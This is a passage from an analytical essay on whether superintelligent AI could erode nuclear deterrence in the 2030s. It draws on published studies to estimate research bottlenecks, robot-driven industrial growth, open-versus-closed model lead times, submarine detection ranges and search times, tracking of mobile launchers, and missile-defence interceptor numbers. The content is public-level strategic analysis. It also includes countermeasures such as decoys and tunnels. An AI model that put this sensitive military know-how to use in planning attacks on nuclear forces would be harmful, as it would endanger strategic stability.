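If the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit to how much extra thinking can raise research effort. At 0.25, even unlimited thinking raises it by only about half. Forethought acknowledges this problem in a footnote to its paper. In an alternative model, extra researchers eventually have little to do except wait for experiments, and the case for a tenfold acceleration "no longer seems clear".

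The lowest elasticity in the table is the estimate for software from Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026). They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With every generation of tool up to autonomous agents, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 180 per cent more sets of changes and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but issued only 30 per cent more releases. Most of the gain disappeared because people still had to review the code and launch the product. More new apps also appeared in major app stores, but total use of new apps didn't rise, judging by ratings and downloads.

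A weapons programme has to test and manufacture weapons as well as review code, so it might lose even more of the gain. But counting releases misses any improvement in their quality, and a government that feared for its survival would probably try harder to remove delays than the average app developer. Review would also be less of a bottleneck if AI became good enough to do it. Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply outside software.

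*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives several reasons to expect fast progress anyway. AI could reanalyse old data, simulate some experiments and plan the rest so carefully that researchers learned much more from each one. This could help weapons designers, who might find signs of submarines in decades of sonar recordings. The paper also points out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computing could advance quickly while medicine made no progress. Such uneven progress is little help to someone building a weapon, because the weapon can't enter service until its slowest part is ready.

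### Robots that build robots

Research would exceed this limit if the number of laboratories and factories grew too. With eight times as many of them and unlimited thinking, research effort in the last column would rise 12-fold instead of 1.5-fold. People who expect an "industrial explosion" think robots could produce this growth by building more robots and the mines, power stations and factories they need.

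In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output, because there aren't enough workers to staff many more factories. A fully automated economy could use nearly all its output to expand. Binder calculates that it would double about once a year with 2017 production methods, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

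Forethought's paper uses a simpler example and gets slower growth. If an automated factory takes two years to build a copy of itself and three-quarters of factories are doing so, the number of factories grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles in about two and a half. The paper suggests growth might eventually be far faster, since a fruit fly population can double its total weight in less than a week. That shows fast reproduction is physically possible, but nobody knows how to make a missile factory reproduce that quickly. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss weekly doublings. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce by themselves, and finally machines build things atom by atom.

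Growth in production would be much slower at first than at its peak. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four. A forecast for the 2030s depends heavily on these first years.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If all the precision gears that existing factories make went into robots, there would be enough for roughly 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could be making 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. In the *AI 2027* scenario, output reaches a million a month within about a year of superintelligence. Denain and Rivière assume human managers and leave out robots that build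 robots, so their figures don't refute the scenario, but they show how much AI would have to increase production beyond what human managers could achieve.

They also collected examples of how quickly factories have raised production in response to war. The table converts the yearly growth rates into the time production takes to double and to rise tenfold, and includes Binder's basic estimate.

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to rise tenfold |
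|---|---|---|---|
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65 times | 5 months | 1.5 years |
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 2.8 times | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| Fully automated economy, Binder | 2 times | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7 times | 16 months | 4.3 years |

Wartime America therefore expanded fighter production faster than Binder expects a fully automated economy to grow, by diverting workers and factories from other production, such as cars. A government that wanted a few hundred satellites or a few thousand undersea drones could do the same today, without waiting for an industrial explosion. Self-building industry matters most for arsenals too large for the existing economy to produce.

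### A lead of months and a delay of years

The leading AI developers are only months ahead of their competitors. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to estimate the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. Pimpale's estimate of a seven-month American lead over China falls within both the four-to-seven-month and four-to-eight-month ranges.

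These figures compare release dates, so they would understate the lead of a company that did not release its best model. They also provide little information about weapons research, for which no public test exists.

Seven months is about a fifth of the time the Manhattan Project took and a twentieth of GAO's 11-year average. If two countries began seven months apart and took equally long to field the same weapon, the leader would have it alone for seven months, but if the follower took eight months less than the leader, the follower would have it first, by one month.

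Differences in building speed could easily be that large. Denain and Rivière think a new robot factory would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no object, and typically two years or more elsewhere. Suppose an American company develops the necessary AI first, starts on a new factory at once, and finishes in month 24. A Chinese company that gets the AI in month seven would finish in month 13 to 16. The American company could stay ahead by converting an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months, but only while suitable plants remained. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state might lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial race by building faster.

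A short lead gives a larger advantage when progress is faster. If a century of progress happened in a decade, seven months of research would equal nearly six years at the ordinary pace. In an economy that doubled every year, a seven-month lead would give the leader 1.5 times its rival's production, and a two-year lead would give it four times as much. If AI research effort grew fivefold a year, as in Forethought's cautious scenario, a seven-month lead would give the leader about 2.6 times its rival's research effort. In the fastest scenario, with 25-fold annual growth, the leader would have 6.5 times as much.

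But those ratios stay constant if both sides grow at the same rate. The leader would keep designing better weapons, its rival would produce similar designs seven months later, and both would have to wait for factories. The gap would widen only if the leader grew faster, for example by using its AI to improve that AI, or if the rival could not copy the leader's advances, perhaps because it lacked advanced chips. A rival that stole the leader's best model would immediately close most of the gap in AI.

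A lead of several months matters much more for cyberattacks and for better analysis of existing satellite images, because neither needs a factory. In these areas, a seven-month lead might be long enough to exploit a weakness before the rival found and repaired it.

### Adding the delay to the arrival date

The table adds three possible delays to three arrival dates from the forecasts in the previous section. Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI to match top experts at nearly everything around 2029, and Eli Lifland expects this around 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI in 2050. Three years is how long a successful crash programme takes. Eight years is how long today's average programme would take if design were instant, under the split assumed earlier. Fifteen years gives an ordinary programme four extra years to run late or to equip more than its first units.

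| AI arrives | 3-year delay | 8-year delay | 15-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | **2032** | **2037** | 2044 |
| 2033 | **2036** | 2041 | 2048 |
| 2050 | 2053 | 2058 | 2065 |

Only the three dates in bold fall in the 2030s. All nine would be later if AI took another year or two to go from matching experts to greatly exceeding them. A two-year delay would move the bold dates to 2034, 2038 and 2039, all still in the 2030s. A three-year delay would move the last of them to 2040.

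For new hardware to enter service by the end of 2039, superintelligence would have to arrive by the end of 2036 if the delay is three years, or by the end of 2031 if it is eight. With a 15-year delay, it would have had to arrive by the end of 2024. The estimates in the previous section were about a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence before 2030 and another 30 to 40 per cent during the 2030s. If the chance for the 2030s is spread evenly across the decade, the chance that some AI-designed weapon enters service in time is about a third with a three-year delay and about one in six with an eight-year delay. The chance that such a weapon defeats a nuclear deterrent must be lower.

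Anyone who expects a decisive lead in the 2030s therefore has to assume that superintelligence arrives early and that several large projects run at crash-programme speed at the same time. They also have to assume that the lead grows or that the rival can't copy it, because otherwise the rival gets similar weapons a few months later.

Deterrence could survive even fast weapons development, as long as the rival responds before the leader finishes. Years of visible construction and satellite launches would make it easier for the rival to respond in time.

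Fear of the weapons could drive a rival to sabotage or preventive attack even if the weapons never arrive, but a gap of three to eight years between superintelligence and the weapons would give the rival more time to negotiate or adapt. It would also add factories and launch sites to the data centres the rival could attack.

The case against rapid change depends on delays similar to today's persisting after superintelligence arrives. That is a reasonable forecast for an unreformed, peacetime Pentagon, but much less so for a government that pursues AI-designed weapons as urgently as the United States pursued the atomic bomb in 1942, especially if robots have begun to build the factories.

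## Whether submarines and mobile missiles could be found

Faster research and cheaper factories would expose hidden forces only if they emit or reflect a signal that some sensor can detect. A truck on an open road reflects light and radar all the time, but seawater blocks nearly every signal from a submarine except sound.

### What can sense a submarine

Salt water conducts electricity, so a radio wave that enters it drives small electric currents that use up the wave's energy. The wave loses almost two-thirds of its strength over a distance of about

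250/√*f* metres

where *f* is its frequency in hertz. For a radar at one gigahertz, a billion hertz, that distance is 8 millimetres. For the 20-kilohertz signals that carry orders to submarines, it is 1.8 metres. Better software can't make radar see a hull 100 metres down, because no usable echo comes back.

Sound travels much further underwater than light or radio waves. Passive sonar uses a set of underwater microphones to pick up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. By comparing when a sound reaches each microphone, a computer can work out the submarine's direction but usually not its distance, so the hunter has to move around to locate it. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo, which gives the distance, but the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the hunter can hear the echo.

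*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) collects published estimates of what each kind of sensor can do. The passive sonar figures come from a Chinese naval study of how well American equipment would detect Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a 250-km-wide passage into the Pacific. The lidar depth comes from Pimpale.

| Sensor | What it picks up | Range or depth | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
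| Passive sonar towed by a ship | Machinery and propeller noise | 1–6 km for a slow submarine, 3–49 km for a fast one | Slow targets, background noise, shallow water |
| Passive sonar on the seabed | The same noise | 5–63 km for a slow submarine, 50–90 km for a fast one | The same, and it can't move |
| Active sonar | Echoes from the hull | 3.5–5 km in the Yellow Sea | Season, depth, and warning the target |
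| Magnetic sensor | The steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field | About 1 km | Signal fades very fast with distance |
| Electric-field sensor | Fields from different metals in the hull | Tens of metres | Natural electrical noise |
| Lidar (laser light from a satellite) | Light reflected by the hull | About 200 metres down | Cloud and murky water |
| Radar images of the sea surface | Wakes that reach the surface | No reliable figure | Deep or slow submarines, strong wind |

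Some developers claim that quantum magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields extremely precisely, could detect a missile submarine at 6 km. A submarine's magnetic signal falls with the cube of distance, so at 6 km it is 216 times weaker than at 1 km. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* describes tracking submarines this way only as a potential use. Stefanick adds that a decoy with a similar magnetic field would easily fool such a sensitive instrument.

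A satellite in low orbit moves about 7 km a second, so a lidar on board would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to land three on a hull 10 metres wide. Stefanick estimates that this would take a 2-kilowatt laser. A beam 10 metres wide would cover about 6,000 square km a day. Covering 10 million square km daily would take about 1,650 beams even if they all stayed over the search area, which is impossible from low orbit. Clouds also cover between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, and any object about 10 metres across could look like a submarine.

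Radar might detect a submarine's wake, though not the submerged submarine itself. A moving hull stirs up turbulence and slow underwater waves, which can spread upwards and change the pattern of ripples on the surface. American and Soviet scientists began studying this in the 1970s. In a Chinese simulation that Stefanick quotes, radar could sometimes identify a wake, but the chance fell dramatically if the submarine was deep or slow or the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually deep and slow. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar satellites can reliably track them in the open ocean.

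### Claims of a transparent ocean

Recent claims go well beyond these results. Asia Times reports a forecast by an expert named Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, as radar made the skies transparent in the twentieth century. It also reports Chinese articles claiming that a sensor network could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a British defence institute, reply that this would take many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how each target sounds. The Guardian observed in 2025 that most announcements of detection breakthroughs came from China and that many were speculative.

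Some of the equipment for finding submarines already exists. Small Wars Journal describes China's Transparent Ocean Initiative, which aims to monitor the South China Sea from the seabed to space. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* reports that Chinese and Russian forces shared tracks of ships and aircraft in real time during an exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025. This is evidence of good communications, but it does not show that either navy can find a quiet submarine in deep water. According to the Hoover Institution's *Submarines*, China is getting better at searching for American submarines, but they are still quite good at evading detection.

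*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026), the most recent academic assessment, examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It finds that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. This is strong evidence that the technologies now under discussion will not expose submarines, but weaker evidence against a technology that superintelligent AI might discover.

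### How long a search takes

An underwater drone that travels at 10 km/h and can detect submarines up to 5 km away on either side would sweep a strip 10 km wide, or 2,400 square km a day. Covering 10 million square km every day would take about 4,200 of these drones, or about 42,000 if they could detect submarines only 0.5 km away.

The published range for towed sonar against a slow submarine is 1 to 6 km, which would require about 21,000 drones at 1 km or 3,500 at 6 km. Those ranges are optimistic for small drones, which can't tow as long an array as a ship can.

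Drones can also use much of their fuel travelling to and from the search area. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h. If its base were 1,000 km from the search area, the round trip would leave 780 km for searching, or 28 per cent of the total distance. Keeping enough drones in the search area would then take a fleet of roughly 13,000 to 80,000, before allowing for refuelling and repairs.

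Stefanick analyzes a search by crewed attack submarines, which are faster and can stay at sea for months. He assumes that five Russian or Chinese missile submarines are hiding in 3 million square km of sea and that the United States sends ten attack submarines to find them. He makes the search unrealistically easy by also assuming that the Americans know which fifth of the area each target is in, detect everything within 10 km, have no false alarms and meet no resistance.

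Two attack submarines search each fifth, which is 600,000 square km. Together they sweep 400 square km an hour, so a complete search takes 1,500 hours, or about 63 days. That would find every target if the targets stayed still. If they move, they can wander into water that the hunters have already searched, and the chance of finding a particular one after *t* days becomes

1 − e^(−*t*/63)

By this formula, a 95 per cent chance of finding any given target takes about three times as long as a complete search, or roughly 180 days. The chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent after 60 days and still only 77 per cent after 180.

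A disarming attack requires knowing every target's location at nearly the same moment. On Stefanick's assumptions, the United States would need about 2,900 attack submarines to have a 99 per cent chance of finding each of the five missile submarines within one day. It had 50 attack submarines in 2022. American missile submarines patrol an area about ten times larger, so they would be even harder to find.

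Better sensors would shorten the search in proportion to their range. If AI doubled the detection range to 20 km, a complete search would take 31 days. A tenfold increase to 100 km would cut the time to about six days, but 100 km exceeds even the seabed array's best range in the Chinese study.

### Following submarines from port

An attacker that follows a submarine from port doesn't have to search for it later. The United States did this successfully in the Cold War. Stefanick quotes Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, who said of Soviet missile submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were".

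Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green concluded in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, a 2015 article, that American intelligence against Soviet submarines and mobile missiles was much better than most deterrence theorists had assumed. Seabed microphones picked up noisy Soviet submarines at long range, and quieter American submarines followed them. John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, helped the Soviet Union learn how exposed its submarines were, and it then built quieter ones.

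This history is the best reason to be careful with reassuring public studies. During the tracking, an outsider relying on published research would have thought Soviet submarines were much safer than they were. A similar breakthrough in the 2030s would probably also be kept secret.

The conditions that allowed the United States to track Soviet submarines during the Cold War have largely gone. The United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, nearly twice as many as in 2022. Russian submarines are now almost as quiet as American ones, and Chinese submarines are improving. Nuclear submarines have become so hard to hear that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its old advantage.

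Drones might follow submarines instead. No present drone could last for a whole patrol, so each would have to hand over to another. Stefanick assumes that a drone can signal to others up to 10 km away, so another drone would have to be within 10 km wherever the handover happened. Spacing drones 10 km apart over 10 million square km would take about 100,000 of them, with many more in transit or under repair. He considers this impractical.

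That number is far smaller if the drone can report its position to headquarters without being heard. With the Dalian drone's range and a base 1,000 km away, each drone could follow a submarine for about three and a half days, so twenty drones sent out one after another could cover a 70-day patrol. Twenty drones per submarine is easily affordable, so the plan depends much more on secret communication than on mass production.

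The submarine could still outrun the drones. At 19 km/h, the same drone would run out of power after about 30 hours and 560 km. Stefanick thinks small nuclear reactors might eventually solve this, but the drones would then need so much quietening equipment that they would approach attack submarines in size and cost. AI would help a drone steer, recognise sounds and guess where its target was going, but it wouldn't give the drone more energy unless it also helped engineers invent a better power source.

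### What AI would do for each side at sea

AI's clearest contribution is to pick out faint submarine noises among those of ships, waves and animals. But shipping has recently been raising background noise in the Barents Sea by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in noise power. If sound weakens with the square of distance, a decade's increase cuts the detection range by about two-thirds. AI would need to recognise signals ten times fainter relative to the noise to offset this. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming water is also shortening sonar ranges in most of the areas it studies.

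False alarms limit every method. Suppose a system divides 10 million square km into squares 1 km on a side and checks each one every hour. Even if it wrongly reports a submarine only once in a million checks, it will produce 240 false alarms a day. Computers can discard many of these by testing whether successive reports fit the path of one submarine. But Stefanick explains that when false alarms are dense enough, a tracking program fails even with unlimited computing power, because it can link the reports into several plausible paths and the data don't show which one is real.

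Defenders can exploit this. China and Russia keep their missile submarines in "bastions", areas near home that they protect with aircraft, mines and underwater sensors. A Russian drone called Surrogat is designed to imitate a submarine and has an advertised range of about 1,400 km, although its operational status is uncertain. Winter-Levy suggests loudspeakers, which would be even simpler.

The hunting submarines can also be found. In Stefanick's example, two attack submarines take 63 days on average to find a randomly moving target. If the defender's sensors would take 20 days on average to find one of the hunters, the defender has a 76 per cent chance of finding a hunter before its own submarine is found. Doubling the number of sensors raises that to 86 per cent. The defender can also send its submarine over sensors whose positions it knows, to detect any submarine following it.

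In submarine detection, AI may help the defender more than the attacker. A fixed sensor can record background noise for years, and the defender knows when its own submarines pass by, so it has better data for training a detection program than the attacker, which has only fragmentary data.

The attacker would also pay far more than the defender. *Rewriting the Rules of Submarine Stealth*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, puts the cost of a Virginia-class attack submarine at about $4.3 billion. Ten would cost $43 billion, and the 2,900 needed for a one-day search would cost over $12 trillion. Even if AI cut the price of each submarine to a tenth, the 2,900 would cost more than $1 trillion, while a decoy needs little more than a drone and a loudspeaker.

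Stefanick concludes that American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond, which includes all of the 2030s. His reasons depend on energy, noise and the size of the sea, so much of his argument would still hold if AI improved. But he considers only present and foreseeable technology, and he recommends that the United States keep studying ocean physics in case it has missed a combination of effects that would reveal submarines.

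Cote (2019) is also less reassuring about smaller navies, warning that a missile submarine's safety depends heavily on whose it is and who is looking for it. Britain normally has only one at sea, so an attacker that waited outside a well-known port and managed to follow it would have found Britain's whole deployed force.

### Why a moving launcher is hard to hit

Without an ocean to hide them, mobile launchers survive mainly because they can move after being photographed and before a weapon arrives. A launcher travelling at 40 km/h could be anywhere within a circle of about 140 square km after 10 minutes and 1,260 square km after 30.

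The table shows how quickly this becomes unmanageable if one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, an area of about 28 square km, and the attacker has to cover the whole circle. The last column applies this calculation to China's 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental-range missiles. An attacker would actually need somewhat more warheads, because the areas they destroy would have to overlap.

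| Time since the launcher was last seen | Area it could be in | Warheads needed for 132 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 square km | 160 |
| 10 minutes | 140 square km | 650 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 square km | 5,900 |
| 60 minutes | 5,030 square km | 23,500 |

The United States has 1,770 deployed warheads. If it used all of them, the total time to take an image, analyse it, give the order and deliver the weapon would have to stay below about 16 minutes. An intercontinental missile's flight alone takes about 30 minutes, but Pimpale notes that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in less than 10.

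Roads make the attacker's job easier. A launcher on a mountain road with no junctions could be at most 20 km away in either direction after 30 minutes. One warhead covers about 6 km of road, so seven would be enough instead of 44. Launchers also spend much of their time parked. If each one moves for one hour in every 12, only about one in eight would be moving at some point during a 30-minute missile flight. That would still leave around 16 of China's 132 launchers moving.

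An attacker could avoid covering large areas by correcting the weapon's course during flight. The attacker would then have to keep watching every launcher until the weapon arrived, and the weapon would have to be able to receive and use new instructions.

### What satellites and AI could see

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes. Because the Earth turns beneath it, the satellite may get a useful view of a particular place only about twice a day. The gap between views is called the revisit time. If each satellite in a constellation passed twice a day and the constellation's passes were evenly spaced, 24 satellites would give a revisit time of 30 minutes, 144 five minutes and 720 one minute.

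Current satellite constellations are slower. Stefanick reports that combinations of satellites can revisit most areas of the ocean at least every few hours, and expects the gaps between passes to shrink over the next 20 years. A launcher travelling at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 45,000 square km after three hours.

Ordinary cameras need daylight and clear skies. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it can miss a launcher behind a hill or in a forest. Some radars detect moving vehicles by the change in the echo's frequency, but they lose a vehicle when it stops. A good tracking system would therefore combine several kinds of sensor.

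AI can greatly shorten the time it takes to find a mobile missile launcher in an image. If analysts take an hour, the launcher could be anywhere in about 5,000 square km by the time they finish. If AI takes one minute, the area is about 1.4 square km. Sensors already collect useful images of targets on land, but there have been too few people to examine them. AI offers no comparable gain at sea, where the main problem is a lack of signal.

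But AI has to distinguish missile launchers from other trucks. Suppose a million large trucks are on the roads and a program mistakes one in a thousand for a launcher. It would report 1,000 false launchers alongside China's 132 real ones. The attacker could avoid many of these errors by tracking each launcher continuously from its garrison, which would remove the need to identify it again. But if the attacker had a 1 per cent chance of losing each launcher every hour, it would have lost about 28 of the 132 after a day.

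The best-known argument that nuclear forces are becoming harder to hide is *The New Era of Counterforce*, a 2017 article by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. They argue that more accurate weapons have made hardened silos more vulnerable, while better sensors and faster data processing threaten forces that rely on concealment. Their main example is North Korea, where they modelled the coverage of radar satellites and drones and found that most roads would be visible.

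North Korea is a relatively easy place to find mobile missiles because it is small, its air defences are weak, and drones can watch much of it from outside its borders. China is about 80 times larger and could attack drones over its territory or jam satellites. Lieber and Press give good reasons to expect hiding to protect weapons less than it did in the past, but a method that works against North Korea may fail against China.

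Thomas MacDonald's research on tracking mobile missiles focuses on how a defender could respond. He is more optimistic than Lieber and Press that countermeasures could keep the missiles survivable. Pimpale expects satellites and AI to find most launchers even after they disperse, but concedes that a defender can build tunnels and decoys relatively quickly.

Tunnels interrupt the continuous tracking of mobile launchers. If 10 launchers and 30 dummies enter a tunnel system and leave by different exits, the attacker has to identify all 40 again. The attacker could try to trap them by destroying the exits, but it would first need to know where all the exits were.

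Defenders can also try to fool the image-recognition software. In a 2022 study, Andrew Du and colleagues showed that printed patterns on or around a car could hide it from a program that searches aerial photographs. A pattern that fools one program may not fool another, and it won't hide a truck from radar. A defender would also need metal reflectors and heaters to make its dummies and launchers look alike to several sensors at once.

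### The launcher hunts in Iraq and Iran

The best-documented hunt for mobile missiles took place in Iraq in 1991. Iraq fired nearly 90 Scud missiles at Israel and the Gulf states from mobile launchers, and the American-led coalition flew roughly 1,500 sorties against the launchers and related targets. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers. The US Air Force's later *Gulf War Air Power Survey* could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Some of the aircrews' targets were probably decoys or ordinary trucks.

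Aircrews saw missiles being launched on 42 occasions but located the launcher well enough to attack on only eight. Iraqi crews had learned to drive away within minutes. The hunt still had some effect, since Iraq fired much less often after the first ten days or so. Forcing launchers to hide can reduce a conventional bombardment, but it offers little protection from nuclear retaliation, which might need only one launch.

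Sensors and weapons have improved greatly since then. During the 12-day war in June 2025, Israel said it had destroyed about half of Iran's missile launchers. If that figure is right, Israel did far better than the coalition did in Iraq, but Iran still fired missiles until the ceasefire.

AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 campaign didn't eliminate Iran's ability to launch missiles either, since Iranian missiles kept hitting American aircraft and radars. A few surviving launchers would have been enough to do that damage, so it is only weak evidence of what share of the launchers American forces found.

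These hunts were easier in some ways than one against Russia or China would be. The attackers could fly over much of the country and had days or weeks to search. Iraqi and Iranian crews also revealed their positions whenever they fired, whereas a nuclear attacker would need to find the launchers before their first shot. The hunts were harder in another way, because most of the weapons used required an exact location, while an approximate one is enough for a nuclear warhead.

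### Who pays more on land

The costs of finding launchers differ from those of finding submarines because a satellite network that can see 100 launchers can also see 1,000, so adding launchers doesn't force the attacker to buy more satellites. At a hypothetical price of $50 million each, 144 radar satellites would cost $7.2 billion, which a large military power could already afford without help from AI.

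The defender can use dummy launchers to make destroying the targets expensive for the attacker. Suppose the defender builds 300 dummies for $1 million each, or $300 million in all. With a 10-minute delay, the attacker needs about five warheads for each dummy it can't recognise. If a warhead and its share of a missile cost $10 million, attacking all 300 dummies would cost about $15 billion.

AI could change this by recognising the dummies. If it rejected 90 per cent of them, the remaining 30 would still cost the attacker about $1.5 billion, five times what the defender spent. The attacker would have to reject about 98 per cent to spend no more on the dummies than the defender did. It would also have to avoid rejecting real launchers, because mistaking just 2 per cent of China's 132 launchers for dummies would leave two or three of them untouched.

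## Whether retaliation could be blocked by missile defence or cyberattack

An attacker that failed to destroy some submarines or mobile launchers could still escape retaliation if it shot down their missiles or stopped the launch order from reaching them. Outsiders can judge missile defence fairly well, because the physics is public and the United States has tested interceptors for decades. They know much less about how well a nuclear command network would withstand a cyberattack.

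### Three chances to stop a missile

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) is the most detailed public study of how to stop a long-range missile. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists co-chaired it. The table shows how the study describes the three phases of an intercontinental missile's flight.

| Phase | Length | What the defender must hit | Main difficulty |
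|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | 3–5 minutes | A large rocket with a bright exhaust | Reaching it before the engines stop |
| Midcourse | 20–30 minutes | A warhead about a metre long, coasting through space | Telling it from decoys |
| Terminal | Under a minute | The warhead as it falls through the air | Each battery protects only a small area |

The system that now defends the United States is built to intercept warheads in the midcourse phase, while they coast through space. Its 44 interceptors in Alaska and California destroy a warhead by colliding with it. Because space has no air to slow the lighter object, a foil balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many balloons that look like warheads to radar and heat sensors, and can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy.

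Interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, and operators would fire four or five at each incoming object. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success and failures are independent, four would destroy a warhead 96 per cent of the time. The true figure could be lower, because a design flaw could affect all four. Firing four at each of ten objects would also use up 40 of the 44 interceptors, even if nine of the objects were decoy balloons.

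According to Breaking Defense (2022), the Missile Defense Agency disputed the study's first edition, citing recent successful tests and a favourable report from the Pentagon's testing office. That office has more recently assessed that the system can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists partly agree, but they point out that no test up to 2021 had included complex countermeasures.

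In the terminal phase, the air strips away light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so of flight. Even shorter-range missiles are hard to stop. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, and roughly half failed on their own. The American Physical Society's study estimates that Israeli and American defences stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. Those missiles flew less than half as fast as intercontinental warheads. A defence that stopped 80 per cent of nuclear warheads would have only an 11 per cent chance of stopping every warhead in a group of ten.

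### Why one missile needs 1,600 interceptors

Hitting a missile in its boost phase destroys it before it can release warheads or decoys. An interceptor based on land or at sea usually has to be launched from within about 500 km, so it can't reach missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China. Interceptors in orbit can pass over any country, but only briefly.

North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds. Satellites need around 30 seconds to detect the launch, and computers need another 15 to work out where to aim. To protect most of the United States, the interceptor must hit the missile within 165 seconds of launch, which leaves 120 seconds for its flight. The study assumes that the interceptor accelerates at 10 g to 4 km a second, so it would travel about 400 km in that time.

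A circle with a 400-km radius covers about 500,000 square km, or roughly one seven-hundredth of the part of the Earth these interceptors fly over. If 1,600 of them were spread evenly, an average of only about two would be close enough to reach the missile. The defender needs so many because at least one must be in range at every moment.

Ten missiles launched together from the same area need ten interceptors in range at once, which raises the total from 1,600 to 16,000. A new interceptor arrives overhead about every 200 seconds, so 1,600 could stop ten missiles launched further apart than that, but the attacker can choose to launch them all at once.

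| Missiles launched together | Time allowed to decide | Liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 | Solid-fuel Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 400 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 30 seconds | 500 | 3,600 |
| 10 | None | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 5,500 | 36,000 |

These figures are for a system in which every interceptor works and Alaska and some northern cities are left undefended. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome: A Scientific Assessment* estimates that defending the whole continental United States against ten solid-fuel missiles would take about 40,000 interceptors.

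The figure of 1,600 interceptors is often used to show how difficult missile defence is. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives it as the minimum for "reliably" destroying one Hwasong-18, which overstates the result because the calculation makes no allowance for failures. The figure comes from the 2025 study, which used the method of an earlier American Physical Society study. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) reported that the earlier study also found that at least 1,600 interceptors would be needed against one solid-fuel North Korean missile. Electronics have improved over the two decades since, making interceptors lighter, but this has not reduced the number needed, which depends on how long the missile burns and how far an interceptor can fly in that time.

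The defender would need fewer interceptors if the missiles came from widely separated places, since different interceptors could reach each one. But a submarine launches all its missiles from nearly the same spot. If a submarine fired 12 missiles within three minutes and they burned for as long as a Hwasong-18, the defender would need about 19,000 interceptors.

Pimpale's proposed 100,000 orbital interceptors could handle about 60 such missiles launched together. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survive a successful first strike, as he intends. However, a rival could build missiles that burn faster. A 2026 conference abstract, *The "Golden Dome": Space-Based Interceptors and Their Implications*, notes that a missile from the nearest Russian base could already reach Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds. If the defender had to hit a new missile within 100 seconds of launch,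 each interceptor would have time to travel only about 140 km. The defender would then need about 13,000 interceptors per missile, so 100,000 could stop only seven launched together.

### What a rival can do about interceptors

The 2003 study of boost-phase defence considered only countermeasures that some country had already deployed, and Grego and her colleagues repeat its main examples. An attacker can launch several missiles at once, add cheap decoy rockets, release the warhead while the last engine is still burning, or make the missile swerve. It can also attack the interceptors. Only about two would be in range of a launch site, so destroying them would open a gap until others arrived.

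Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) judge in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* that Russia and China could easily acquire highly effective countermeasures to missile defence. The Pentagon lists decoys, jamming, manoeuvring warheads and hypersonic gliders among China's work on defeating missile defences.

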